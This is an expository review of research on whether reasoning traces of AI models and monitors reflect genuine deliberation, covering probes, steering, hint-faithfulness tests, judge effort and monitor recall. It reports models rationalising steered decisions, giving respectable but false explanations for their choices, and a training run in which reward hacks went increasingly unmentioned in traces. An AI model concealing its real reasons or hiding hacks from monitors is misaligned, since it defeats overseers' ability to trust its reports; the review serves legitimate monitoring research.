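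A simple probe that used one token at a time did little better than chance. The version that worked learned which tokens to weigh most heavily and combined them.

In the other method, the experimenter cuts the trace off partway through, prompts the model to answer immediately, and records the probability it gives each option. The experimenter then compares these probabilities with the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Studies of overthinking also cut traces short, but they do so to find when the model could first have answered correctly.

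A probe can pick up information that the model isn't using, and a forced answer may be a guess that the model would soon have dropped. Their results are therefore more convincing when the two methods agree.

Boppana and colleagues compared both methods with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text of partial traces and had to name the answer the reasoning had committed to so far, if any. They call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer already gives the final answer while the text still reads as if the model were deciding.

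### Easy questions and hard ones

The team tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the trace, and the text reader matched their accuracy only later. On the science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

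The team measured the difference in how quickly the methods' accuracy rose over the trace. A difference of zero means that the text revealed the answer at the same rate as the internal measure.

| | Recall questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe against text | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer against text | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, probe against text | 0.435 | 0.227 |
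| gpt-oss-120b, forced answer against text | 0.334 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 shows a large contrast between easy and hard questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap on hard questions is still about half as large as on easy ones, so it would be an overstatement to say that performative reasoning disappears when questions get hard.

One recall question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave over 90% to one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still began by writing that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

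The team removed much of this text by stopping traces once the probe was confident enough. This cut up to 80% of tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, at similar accuracy. But even a small drop in accuracy can matter for monitoring. At one setting, stopping early on recall questions cut 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. A 3% loss is small for a quiz, but if only one session in a hundred is bad, a monitor could miss every bad one and lose just 1% of its accuracy.

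An early answer may still be followed by careful checking. If a person recognises the right option immediately and then rules out the others to be safe, an observer could predict the answer early and the later steps would usually change nothing. The same would be true of someone who checks only superficially, so average accuracy curves can't distinguish the two. The difference would appear when the first impression was wrong, because the careful person would sometimes catch the mistake.

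Boppana and colleagues' evidence on reversals is more direct. They had Gemini label every step where a trace backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered an earlier point. If models wrote such passages for show, the passages should appear just as often when the model was sure of its answer all along. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. Those traces had about 20 reversals per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in the rest. For outright backtracking, the figures were 1 and 3 per 1,000.

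These are rates per step, so they don't just reflect longer traces containing more of everything. In one example, about what a line of Python code would print, DeepSeek-R1 was about 90% confident in an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38, the model noted that the question specified Python 3, and its answer and the probe's prediction both changed.

The abstract overstates this finding, though. It describes reversals as occurring almost exclusively in responses with large shifts of belief, but in the figures above, the confident traces had nearly half as many reversals per step as the others. The timing is also unclear. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this didn't hold on the science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, the reversals tended to come before the shifts, which might mean that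 writing them caused the shifts. These patterns also depended heavily on how close together the team required a reversal and a shift to be. So backtracking is some evidence that a question was still open, and better evidence than length, but a reader can't assume that any particular "wait" reflects real doubt.

Among versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, the probe could generally predict the final answer earlier in the reasoning of larger models. For the smallest, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A more capable monitor may therefore have decided more cases by the time it starts to write.

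### Decisions made before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a choice closer to a monitor's, because it has only two outcomes. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a user's request and a list of software tools, and each model had to decide whether to call a tool or reply without one. A simple probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted that decision with an AUROC above 90% for both models on both benchmarks, and above 95% in three of the four cases. The probe's early reading matched its reading at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early reading may have been wrong.

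A probe only shows that the information is there. To test whether it affects the decision, the team pushed the model's internal state in the opposite direction, a technique known as steering. They averaged the activations for requests where the model called a tool (μ₊) and for those where it didn't (μ₋), and took the difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

They then added a multiple of that difference to the model's activations h as it worked:

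h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. At the strongest settings, the push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A push of similar size in an unrelated direction reversed none, so the effect wasn't just general disruption.

Steering also tended to make traces longer. The team sorted its results into 16 groups by model, benchmark, steering direction and whether the decision changed. The average trace grew in 13 groups, including all eight where the decision changed. But the largest increase, from an average of 208 tokens to 477, was in a group where the team steered Qwen3-4B away from calling tools and it still called them.

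One user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Without steering, Qwen3-4B called the salon-finding tool after five sentences of reasoning. When the team steered it away from tools, it wrote nearly three times as much, mostly about whether the city name needed a state, and then told the user that the query was incomplete. Another user asked the model to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered toward tools, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

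In these cases, the model clearly wrote more without being more careful. The request and the tools were the same in both runs, so there was no more evidence to examine. The model wrote more because something unrelated to the evidence was influencing its decision. A reader who saw only the long salon trace could easily think the model was being careful about missing details.

The longer traces often contained rationalisation, in which a model produces reasons to fit a decision that something else caused. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with its original and sorted the change into one of six categories. In 156 of the 161 traces where steering had made the model call a tool and both judges chose the same category, the model either invented supporting facts or acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it.

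The experiment doesn't quite show that models decide first and reason afterwards. The team kept steering the model while it wrote, so the steering could have acted through the reasoning as well as the initial leaning. The models were also small, and nobody steers a monitor this way in normal use. For gpt-oss-20b, which the team probed but did not steer, early probe readings agreed less with later ones.

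### Influences that the trace leaves out

Other experiments show that written reasoning can change an answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always include Einstein. They then inserted an instruction to avoid Einstein, with a reason, at the start of the model's reasoning. Across 50 such questions, the expected name or item appeared in over 99% of lists without the insertion. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, chosen as an absurd one, it appeared in 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8% of those from two Qwen3 models.

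So these models can act on what their traces contain. But the inserted sentence was close to an order, and it fixed the answer before the model had done any reasoning. A model could obey such a sentence and still, on an ordinary question, write pages of reasoning that don't change its answer.

The same team then asked the models why they had left the item out. When the real reason was the absurd one, DeepSeek-R1 admitted it 5% of the time, Qwen3-235B 18% and Qwen3-8B 1%. They usually gave a respectable explanation instead, such as wanting a diversity of fields. When the real reason sounded plausible, Qwen3-235B admitted it 71% of the time. An operator who asks a monitor to explain a verdict afterwards may therefore get a sensible but wrong explanation, and this seems most likely when the real reason was bad.

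The original trace can also omit influences on the answer. In the standard test, an experimenter adds a hint to a question, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and selects the cases where the model switches to A. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, it is counted as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small models with three kinds of hint. For every combination of model and hint, at least 80% of traces were unfaithful by this measure, similar to earlier results.

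However, they dispute what that failure means. A trace compresses a lot of computation into a few sentences, so it can leave something out and still describe reasoning that mattered. To check, they replaced each trace that had failed the hint test with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so traces that never mentioned the hint had still affected answers. The team also found that part of a hint's effect can come through reasoning that doesn't mention it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments in favour of A, and those arguments might then lead it to choose A.

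This is a good reason not to treat a trace's failure to mention a hint as proof that the trace had no effect on the answer. It gives only limited support to the view that answers depend on the trace, because even in the 60% case, removing the whole trace left 40% of answers unchanged.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% over 16 traces, which they take as a sign that single traces are often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would get about the same score, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89, and someone reading one of those traces would usually see no mention of the hint. For hints in metadata or in visual marks beside the answers, sampling more traces made little difference.

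Omissions from a reasoning trace matter more when a model is monitoring an agent than when it is answering quiz questions. Suppose the agent writes in a log that the security team approved a change, and that line leads the monitor to pass the session. If the trace discusses only the code, that reasoning may well have contributed to the verdict, but a human reviewer would not know that the verdict also rested on an unchecked claim.

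### When training changes what gets written down

A developer's training methods can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed that Google had accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which come from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model.

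Over that run, mentions of hacking in the traces fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which is decent evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less.

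The effect may depend on the strength of the training pressure. *CoT Monitoring* reported in 2025 that a small amount of training against a monitor of the agent's reasoning could make agents more capable and better aligned. In Google's figures, too, nearly two thirds of hacks were still openly mentioned at the end of the run.

Google's run involved a model doing tasks, but a developer could make the same mistake with a monitor. If training rewarded traces that looked careful, or penalised ones that looked hasty, the monitor could learn to write in a careful style without checking more. Its traces would probably get longer too.

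### From answering questions to monitoring

The models in these experiments answered questions, made lists, chose tools or worked on training tasks, but none acted as a monitor. The results apply best where a monitor's work resembles those tasks. Most sessions that a monitor reads are routine, like the recall questions, so it may well write much of its reasoning about them after it has settled on "pass". Ambiguous sessions are more like the hard science questions, where the reasoning was more often genuine. If so, a long trace would be weaker evidence of careful scrutiny in routine sessions than in ambiguous ones.

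Monitoring also differs in ways that could change the result in either direction. A monitor that receives a whole transcript does a lot of computation while reading, before its first reasoning token, so an early verdict might follow a thorough reading. But a monitor with tools can't have taken account of a file it hasn't opened. If a probe could read the monitor's verdict before the monitor opened the file, and the verdict stayed the same whatever the file contained, opening the file would only look like scrutiny.

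Anyone who repeats the probe experiments on monitors will also need to allow for how rare misconduct is. In the invented example of 10,000 sessions, the monitor passed 97.2%, so a probe that always predicted "pass" would match the monitor that often. Early probe readings are informative only if they separate the sessions the monitor will flag from those it will pass.

### Judges that explain a verdict

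Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested AI judges for rationalisation. They gave five open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of summaries of the same document and asked which was better. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so they did not really differ in quality. The team changed only the labels. Some pairs had no labels, and others had labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older, extractive program. In other conditions, the team swapped those labels or used a credible-looking badge that carried no information. In a further condition, the judge gave a verdict with the swapped labels and was then told that they were wrong.

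After that correction, the judges changed their verdicts in 75% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were identical. Some of these changes may reflect a general readiness to back down, because judges can take news of a mistake as an invitation to reconsider.

The other results on labels are harder to interpret. The team's main measure is the share of all movement in verdicts that went towards the summary favoured by the label. With the original labels it was 1.00 for every judge, but it doesn't measure how often the labels changed a verdict. It would also be 1.00 if they had changed only one verdict in a hundred, in the expected direction. With the labels swapped, the score was about zero, although a judge that simply followed labels should have followed the swapped ones too.

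Swapping the labels changed the explanations even when the verdict stayed the same, by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). That is hard to believe, since unrelated texts would already score 0.5 and these were explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. A separate measure of whether the explanation echoed the label was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B but no higher than 0.10 for three of the other judges.

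A test of tone gives clearer figures. The team rewrote one summary to sound more confident without changing its content, and compared three ways of asking for a verdict:

| | Verdicts that moved towards the confident summary | Explanations that echoed the confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief explanation | 4 to 11 points | 48% to 67% |
| Judging by set criteria | 8 to 14 points | 50% to 70% |
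| Evidence first, then scores, then verdict | 0 to 2 points | 18% to 26% |

Asking judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency seems to have made them slightly easier to sway. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone raised scores on criteria such as fluency. If so, the added structure gave the judge more ways to justify a preference it already had. The order of writing may also have contributed. The team says that notes and scores come before the verdict in this method, but the output format in its prompt puts the verdict first and the explanation second.

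The most resistant method requires the judge to write notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, before giving any verdict. The judge can't change the notes afterward, and must use only them to score the summaries before ranking the summaries. With this method, judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after learning that the labels were wrong.

Part of that stability comes from ties. Judges using this method correctly called 82% to 94% of the matched pairs equal when they saw no labels, but a judge that nearly always declares a tie gives a misleading cue little opportunity to change its verdict. A monitor that has to flag or pass a session can't declare a tie. The study also has no confidence intervals, and its judges wrote a few sentences rather than long reasoning traces. In the basic version, they gave the verdict first, so the explanation couldn't have helped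 produce it. A reasoning monitor writes its trace before the verdict, so the trace can influence the verdict but doesn't necessarily do so.

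## What happens when a judge is made to reason more

The last of the four premises is that examining the evidence more closely gives better verdicts. The experiments that test it vary how much a judge reasons about the same cases, not how closely it examines the evidence, so if verdicts don't improve, that could also mean the extra reasoning examined nothing new. Most of these experiments use judges that compare two answers or mark one answer right or wrong, because the correct verdict in these tasks is usually known.

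### Switching reasoning on

Some of the most favourable results come from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The team tested three small Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and used the same prompt in both modes. The judge saw a user's request and two replies, and picked the better one. The pairs came from RewardBench, a standard test for judges, and the team showed each pair in both orders so that a judge could not do well by favouring whichever reply came first.

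| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, no reasoning | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| 0.6B, reasoning | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| 1.7B, no reasoning | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| 1.7B, reasoning | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| 4B, no reasoning | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 4B, reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

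Accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, and the 4B model gained 10.5 points on average. Every model gained about 20 points on mathematics and code. On hard chat, where the differences between replies are subtle, the largest model gained 19 points and the smallest gained 2. Random guessing would score 50%, so the smallest model could not really judge hard chat or safety in either mode, and reasoning made almost no difference to its accuracy there.

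Reasoning also made the 4B judge less likely to change its verdict when distractions were added, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one reply. Averaged over six kinds of distraction, the share of verdicts that stayed the same rose from about 85% to 91%.

Safety was the exception to the general pattern. With the 4B model, a judge that had a detailed rubric but did not reason scored 95.3% on safety, compared with 87.7% for one that reasoned without a rubric. The rubric explained what a proper refusal looks like and warned against refusing harmless requests. Jayarao and colleagues report that the rubric did better than reasoning at every model size, but it lowered the smallest model's accuracy, to 44.0%. Their main results don't include a judge with both the rubric and reasoning. Still, the two larger models judged safety more accurately with the rubric alone than with reasoning alone.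 An operator whose monitor makes mistakes about what counts as misconduct might therefore do better to rewrite its instructions than to make it reason more.

### Judgments that take several steps

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, repeated the comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three sets of paired answers, including RewardBench. With reasoning, overall accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. The effect varied widely by subject. The gains were clearest in mathematics and coding but small in safety and general knowledge, and in some cases reasoning made the judge worse.

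The judges without reasoning were still prompted to give a short explanation before the verdict, so the experiment compares a few sentences with a long trace. With reasoning, the two larger models wrote about six times as many tokens, and the smallest wrote 19 times as many. Jayarao and colleagues report a smaller increase for their 4B judge, which used 1.8 times as much computation with reasoning, but they measured all computation, including the reading. For example, if a judge reads 1,000 tokens and reasoning increases its output from 200 tokens to 1,200, its output grows sixfold, but the total number of tokens it processes grows only from 1,200 to 2,200, or 1.8 times.

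Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and describe three patterns. In one, the verdict depends on something the judge has to work out. For example, a mathematics problem required finding how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. There are seven multiples of 7 in that range, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 8. One of the two solutions miscounted the factors from 49. Without reasoning, the judge chose that solution because its explanations were more detailed. With reasoning, it did the calculation, found the mistake and chose the other solution.

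Longer reasoning can also be redundant. Two replies explained why Mars looks red, one citing iron oxide and the other copper oxide. Both versions of the judge identified iron oxide as correct, and the longer trace only restated this.

Finally, reasoning can bring in considerations that lead the judge away from the right verdict. In one example, a medical question had several answer options, including one about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The judge without reasoning picked the correct reply, but the reasoning judge wrongly concluded that the question was mainly about vibration and marked that reply down for choosing a different option.

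This example is less clear than the other two. The judge that got it right thought three of the options were correct, and preferred the winning reply because it was more detailed and settled on a single answer. It used much the same shortcut that had misled it on the mathematics problem, so it may have been lucky. With one published example of each pattern, we can't tell how often reasoning does this kind of harm, but the results for safety and knowledge suggest it happens often enough to cancel out some of the gains.

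There is more systematic evidence that the benefit depends on the task. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter judge to reason before scoring two answers. They compared it with a judge built on the same base model, which had learned by imitating examples. The measure was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct:

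F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The invented monitor with 80% recall was right in 80 of its 278 flags, so its precision is 28.8% and its F1 is 42.3%.

Chen and colleagues estimated what share of cases in each of five subject areas needed reasoning to judge. The reasoning judge's F1 advantage grew by about 2 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in that share. The fit was close, but a line through five data points is weak evidence for an exact rate, and the two judges had also been trained differently. Still, the trend agrees with the pattern Zhang and colleagues found by switching reasoning on and off in a single model.

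### When the judge has the right answer

The results differ when the judge has the reference answer. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), 13 small judges were always given the reference answer and marked solutions as correct or incorrect at two token limits, 10 (enough for a one-word verdict) and 8,192. The judges gave 64,824 verdicts at each limit.

On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges were more accurate with ten tokens, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. The reference answer probably explains most of the difference, because a judge that has one only needs to check whether two numbers match instead of doing the mathematics itself. Also, only the ten-token prompt told the judge to look at nothing but the final answer, which is how the team defined a correct solution. A judge that reasoned at length and objected to a faulty step would have been counted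 as wrong if the final number was right. Some of the apparent harm from reasoning may therefore come from judges marking more strictly.

On general tasks such as commonsense questions, 8 of the 13 judges did better with long reasoning. Qwen3-4B went from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Laddha and colleagues suggest that this kind of inference is hard to make in ten tokens. That explanation seems incomplete, since the judge was given the right answers to these questions too.

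Across all subjects, the benefit of long reasoning depended strongly on how good the judge already was. Of the seven judges that scored below 85% with ten tokens, six improved with long reasoning. Of the six that scored above 85%, five got worse. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 43.2% to 65.5%, while Phi-4, the best judge at ten tokens, fell from 89.6% to 87.2%.

Long reasoning didn't reliably make these judges more consistent either. Laddha and colleagues gave five of them personas, such as a strict or a lenient examiner, and measured how much accuracy varied between personas. With long reasoning, the variation shrank for two judges and grew for three. Phi-4-mini was affected most. An instruction to be strict lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points at ten tokens and by 11.9 points when it could reason. The researchers think the persona made it second-guess correct answers, and that the persona could influence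 the result further with each extra token. The improvement in consistency that Jayarao and colleagues found may not hold for other models or other kinds of pressure.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested larger and more recent models. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions in many fields. Ten models then marked the answers at low and medium effort, using three prompts. Average accuracy was 96.4% at low effort and 96.5% at medium.

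Judging was easy even though the questions are hard, because the judge again had the verified answer and could see that one formula matched another without solving a physics problem. The correct labels also came partly from the judges. If at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct, and they settled the remaining 47 items by hand. All 60 combinations agreed on 429 items, so every judge scored 100% on those by definition, and a mistake they all made would have counted as correct. Effort could affect measured accuracy on only the other 171 items.

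On the 47 ambiguous items, where effort had the most room to matter, accuracy was 64.5% at low effort and 64.2% at medium. But the verdicts differed in about 190 of 1,410 pairs (13.5%), and medium effort corrected about as many errors as it introduced. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can also change its verdict when it reviews the same case twice at the same effort level.

Individual models also differed in how effort affected their errors. GPT-5.6 Terra made 88 errors at low effort and 70 at medium, out of 1,800 verdicts each. DeepSeek V4 Pro made more errors at medium effort (70) than at low (59). Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend low effort where possible. Their advice is sensible for marking answers against a key, but a monitor has no key that lists what an agent did wrong.

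### More effort from a judge that already reasons

Proof grading is a harder test, because a correct proof can take a quite different approach from the reference solution. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), judges received an olympiad problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof. Human experts had scored each proof from 0 to 7, and a score of 6 or more counted as a pass. Grayzel measured how often the judges and the experts agreed on pass or fail.

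Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting and again at high effort:

| | Default | High |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens per proof | about 2,400 | about 10,400 |
| Agreement with humans on pass or fail | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| F1 | 77.1% | 76.1% |
| Cost of 200 gradings | $7.07 | $28.61 |

When made to reason more, the judge, Gemini, wrote more than four times as much and cost four times as much to run, but it agreed with the humans equally often at both settings. Its verdicts changed on ten of the 200 proofs, five for the better and five for the worse. A large benefit is unlikely, but with only ten changes, the test could have missed a true gain or loss of up to about 3 percentage points. Grayzel also ran Gemini only once at each setting.

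GPT-OSS-120B behaved differently. On another sample of 200 proofs, its agreement with the humans rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. Most of the proofs were wrong, so a judge that failed every proof without reading it would have agreed with the humans on 68.5% of them, a figure inferred from the number of passes in the other samples. The model beat that baseline by only 3.5 points at minimal effort and by 15.5 points at the highest. Repeated runs at the highest setting varied by up to about 5 points on the other sample, so the 12-point rise is probably not just luck.

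Grayzel concludes that effort matters a great deal for GPT-OSS-120B and hardly at all for Gemini. But GPT-OSS-120B started from almost no reasoning, while Gemini was already writing 2,400 tokens per proof. If most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand tokens, both models could follow the same curve, with Gemini's default already on the flat part. Testing Gemini at minimal effort, or GPT-OSS-120B at a middle setting, would help distinguish this explanation from a real difference between the models.

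Chen and colleagues tried to train their judge to reason at greater length. It received a bonus of 0.2 points, where a perfect response earned 4.2, whenever its reasoning was longer than 120 tokens, and a penalty if it ran into the token limit. F1 fell from 75.05% to 71.34%, and they conclude that encouraging verbosity doesn't help. But overall agreement with human verdicts stayed at 78.28%. If the F1 score is an average over the three possible verdicts (win, tie and loss), the judge probably became worse at the rarest one. So the experiment shows no benefit from rewarding length, but it is not good evidence that longer reasoning made the judge worse in general.

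### Guard models that don't reason

Guard models resemble monitors more than proof graders do, since they look for something harmful and have no reference answer. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 127,465 examples, each with a label and a written explanation. One version learned to write the explanation and then the label, and the other learned to give only the label.

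The version of the guard that reasoned had an average F1 score of 81.35% across tests of harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals, and the version that didn't reason scored 81.42%. Na trained each version three times, and scores varied by up to about 0.4 points between runs, so the two are effectively tied. With another base model, T5, the version that reasoned scored 7 points lower, though Na puts less weight on this result because it may reflect how that type of model generates text. A much smaller classifier of 395 million parameters, which reads the text once and writes nothing, scored 82.90% with about a hundredth of the reasoning guard's computation.

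Na suggests that the guard decides before it writes its reasoning. When the guard generated its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, and a probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about the same early in the trace as at the end. The stable verdicts are weak evidence by themselves, because a judge that worked out the right answer every time would also be consistent. The probe results are more informative, and they agree with the experiments on recall questions, where models had often settled on an answer early.

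However, Na suggests that the tie may also have occurred because the benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help. It is often obvious from a single reading whether a message asks for help with a crime, so there may be few intermediate steps to work through. Na expects reasoning to be more useful where a policy has several interacting conditions, or where the guard has to look something up. An agent that sends a customer's file to an outside address might be breaking a rule or following an approved request, and the monitor would have to connect several parts of the record to find out which.

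The experiment also tests only one way of producing a reasoning guard, training a small model on written explanations. It provides little evidence about a large model that learned to reason on other tasks and then applies an unfamiliar policy. F1 at an ordinary threshold also doesn't measure how many bad cases a guard catches when very few false alarms are acceptable.

### Errors corrected and errors introduced

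These results are easier to reconcile if we count the verdicts that change. More reasoning can correct a wrong verdict, but it can also overturn a right one. Let a be the judge's accuracy before the change, c the share of its wrong verdicts that extra reasoning corrects, and s the share of its right verdicts that extra reasoning spoils. For a judge with two possible verdicts:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × s

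Suppose extra reasoning corrects half of a judge's errors and spoils only 5% of its correct verdicts. That sounds like an obvious improvement, but the result depends on where the judge started:

| Accuracy before | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 3 points | +17 points |
| 80% | 10 points | 4 points | +6 points |
| 90% | 5 points | 4.5 points | +0.5 points |
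| 95% | 2.5 points | 4.75 points | −2.25 points |

A judge that is already right 95% of the time has far more right verdicts to spoil than errors to correct. To keep the same accuracy after reasoning more, it would have to correct errors at 19 times the rate at which it spoils right verdicts. At 60% accuracy, it would need only 1.5 times the rate.

Gemini's proof grading is a real example. Gemini started with 168 right verdicts and 32 wrong ones. High effort corrected five of the wrong verdicts (16%) and spoiled five of the right ones (3%), so accuracy didn't improve even though extra reasoning was about five times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one. The same arithmetic may help explain why the strongest judges in *SLMJury* tended to lose accuracy while the weakest gained.

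The task matters as well as starting accuracy, because it also affects c and s. Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge gained slightly more on mathematics and code than on hard chat, even though its starting accuracy was higher there (77.1% against 60.1%). When a verdict depends on a calculation, working through it can correct many errors and give the judge good reason to keep its right verdicts. On the question about Mars, there was nothing left to work out. When a verdict depends on an unstated standard, more reasoning may correct the verdict or make it wrong.

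The gain also depends on the model. Llama 3.2 1B gained 22 points overall from long reasoning, whereas the 0.6B Qwen3 judge gained almost nothing on hard chat despite starting below 50%. A judge with low accuracy has more room to improve, but it may not improve if it can't recognise the better reply. The gain also depends on how much the judge already reasons, so the gain from no reasoning to some is a poor guide to the gain from high effort to maximum.

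This is another reason for a monitor to save extra reasoning for ambiguous sessions. It already passes most routine sessions correctly, so any new errors that extra reasoning caused there would mainly be false alarms.

### Judging an agent's steps

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), the experiment closest to monitoring, tested how well judges assess AI agents that operate a computer. The judges had to determine, for example, which part of the task the agent was working on, whether it had completed that part, and whether that part was feasible. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, scored 97.0% at identifying the agent's current goal, compared with 98.4% for people.

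Higher effort generally improved the judges on most of these measures. Raising the effort of a smaller model was often better and cheaper than using a larger one at low effort. This agrees with OpenAI's tests, in which reasoning monitors did better at higher effort, and with gains elsewhere from a single step up in reasoning. For example, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that a judge that had to notice missing information in clinical notes scored 0.546 without reasoning and 0.669 at high effort on an identical prompt.

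But some judges of computer-using agents did better with no reasoning than with a little. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that a low setting may cut reasoning off before it reaches a conclusion, whereas a model that doesn't write out its reasoning can still do some of it internally. If so, moving a monitor from no reasoning to low effort could make it both slower and less accurate.

Judgments of feasibility generally got worse as effort rose, for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The team's explanation is that the longer the judges reasoned, the more they overestimated what could be done. A model that keeps looking for a way to complete a task may eventually find one that sounds plausible. A monitor could make a similar mistake if it kept looking for an innocent explanation of an agent's behaviour, although the team didn't test this. An operator who raises a monitor's effort should therefore test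 each kind of judgment separately, because the average can improve even when one kind gets worse.

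## Catching rare cases with few false alarms

Most of the experiments so far measured a judge's accuracy or F1 at its default threshold, on test sets where good and bad cases were both common. A monitor has to find rare cases. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts show misconduct, a monitor with a 15% false-positive rate would flag almost 15,000 harmless ones, more than most teams could read. The operator would have to raise the threshold, and accuracy at the default setting doesn't show how many of the 100 bad transcripts would still be flagged.

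### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

In October 2025, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning at strict thresholds in *Reasoning's Razor*. They compared models with reasoning on and off in two tasks. In safety detection, the model labelled prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, as a guard model does. In hallucination detection, it read a question, a source text and an answer, and decided whether the text supported the answer.

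The team tested five general-purpose models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, prompting them to reason in one condition and to answer directly in the other. They also tested three models trained to reason (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1), inserting an empty reasoning section to turn the reasoning off. A third group of models, fine-tuned for the tasks, included an 8-billion-parameter Llama safety classifier, trained on the same public collection that Na used, and two hallucination detectors called Lynx.

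To move a threshold, an operator needs a score for each case as well as a verdict. The team took the score from the verdict token. Once the model had finished reasoning, or straight away if reasoning was off, they filled in the start of its answer up to the point where the label belonged. They then read the probabilities the model gave to each label as the next token:

score = P(Unsafe) / (P(Unsafe) + P(Safe))

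If the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to "Unsafe" and 0.24 to "Safe", the score is 0.75. The team raised the score threshold until at most 1% of harmless cases scored above it, then measured recall at that threshold.

In the fine-tuned safety classifier, reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 40.0% without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. The table applies the classifier's results to the 100,000 transcripts:

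| False-positive rate | False alarms | Bad cases caught without reasoning | Bad cases caught with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 100 | 20 | 4 |
| 1% | 999 | 40 | 14 |
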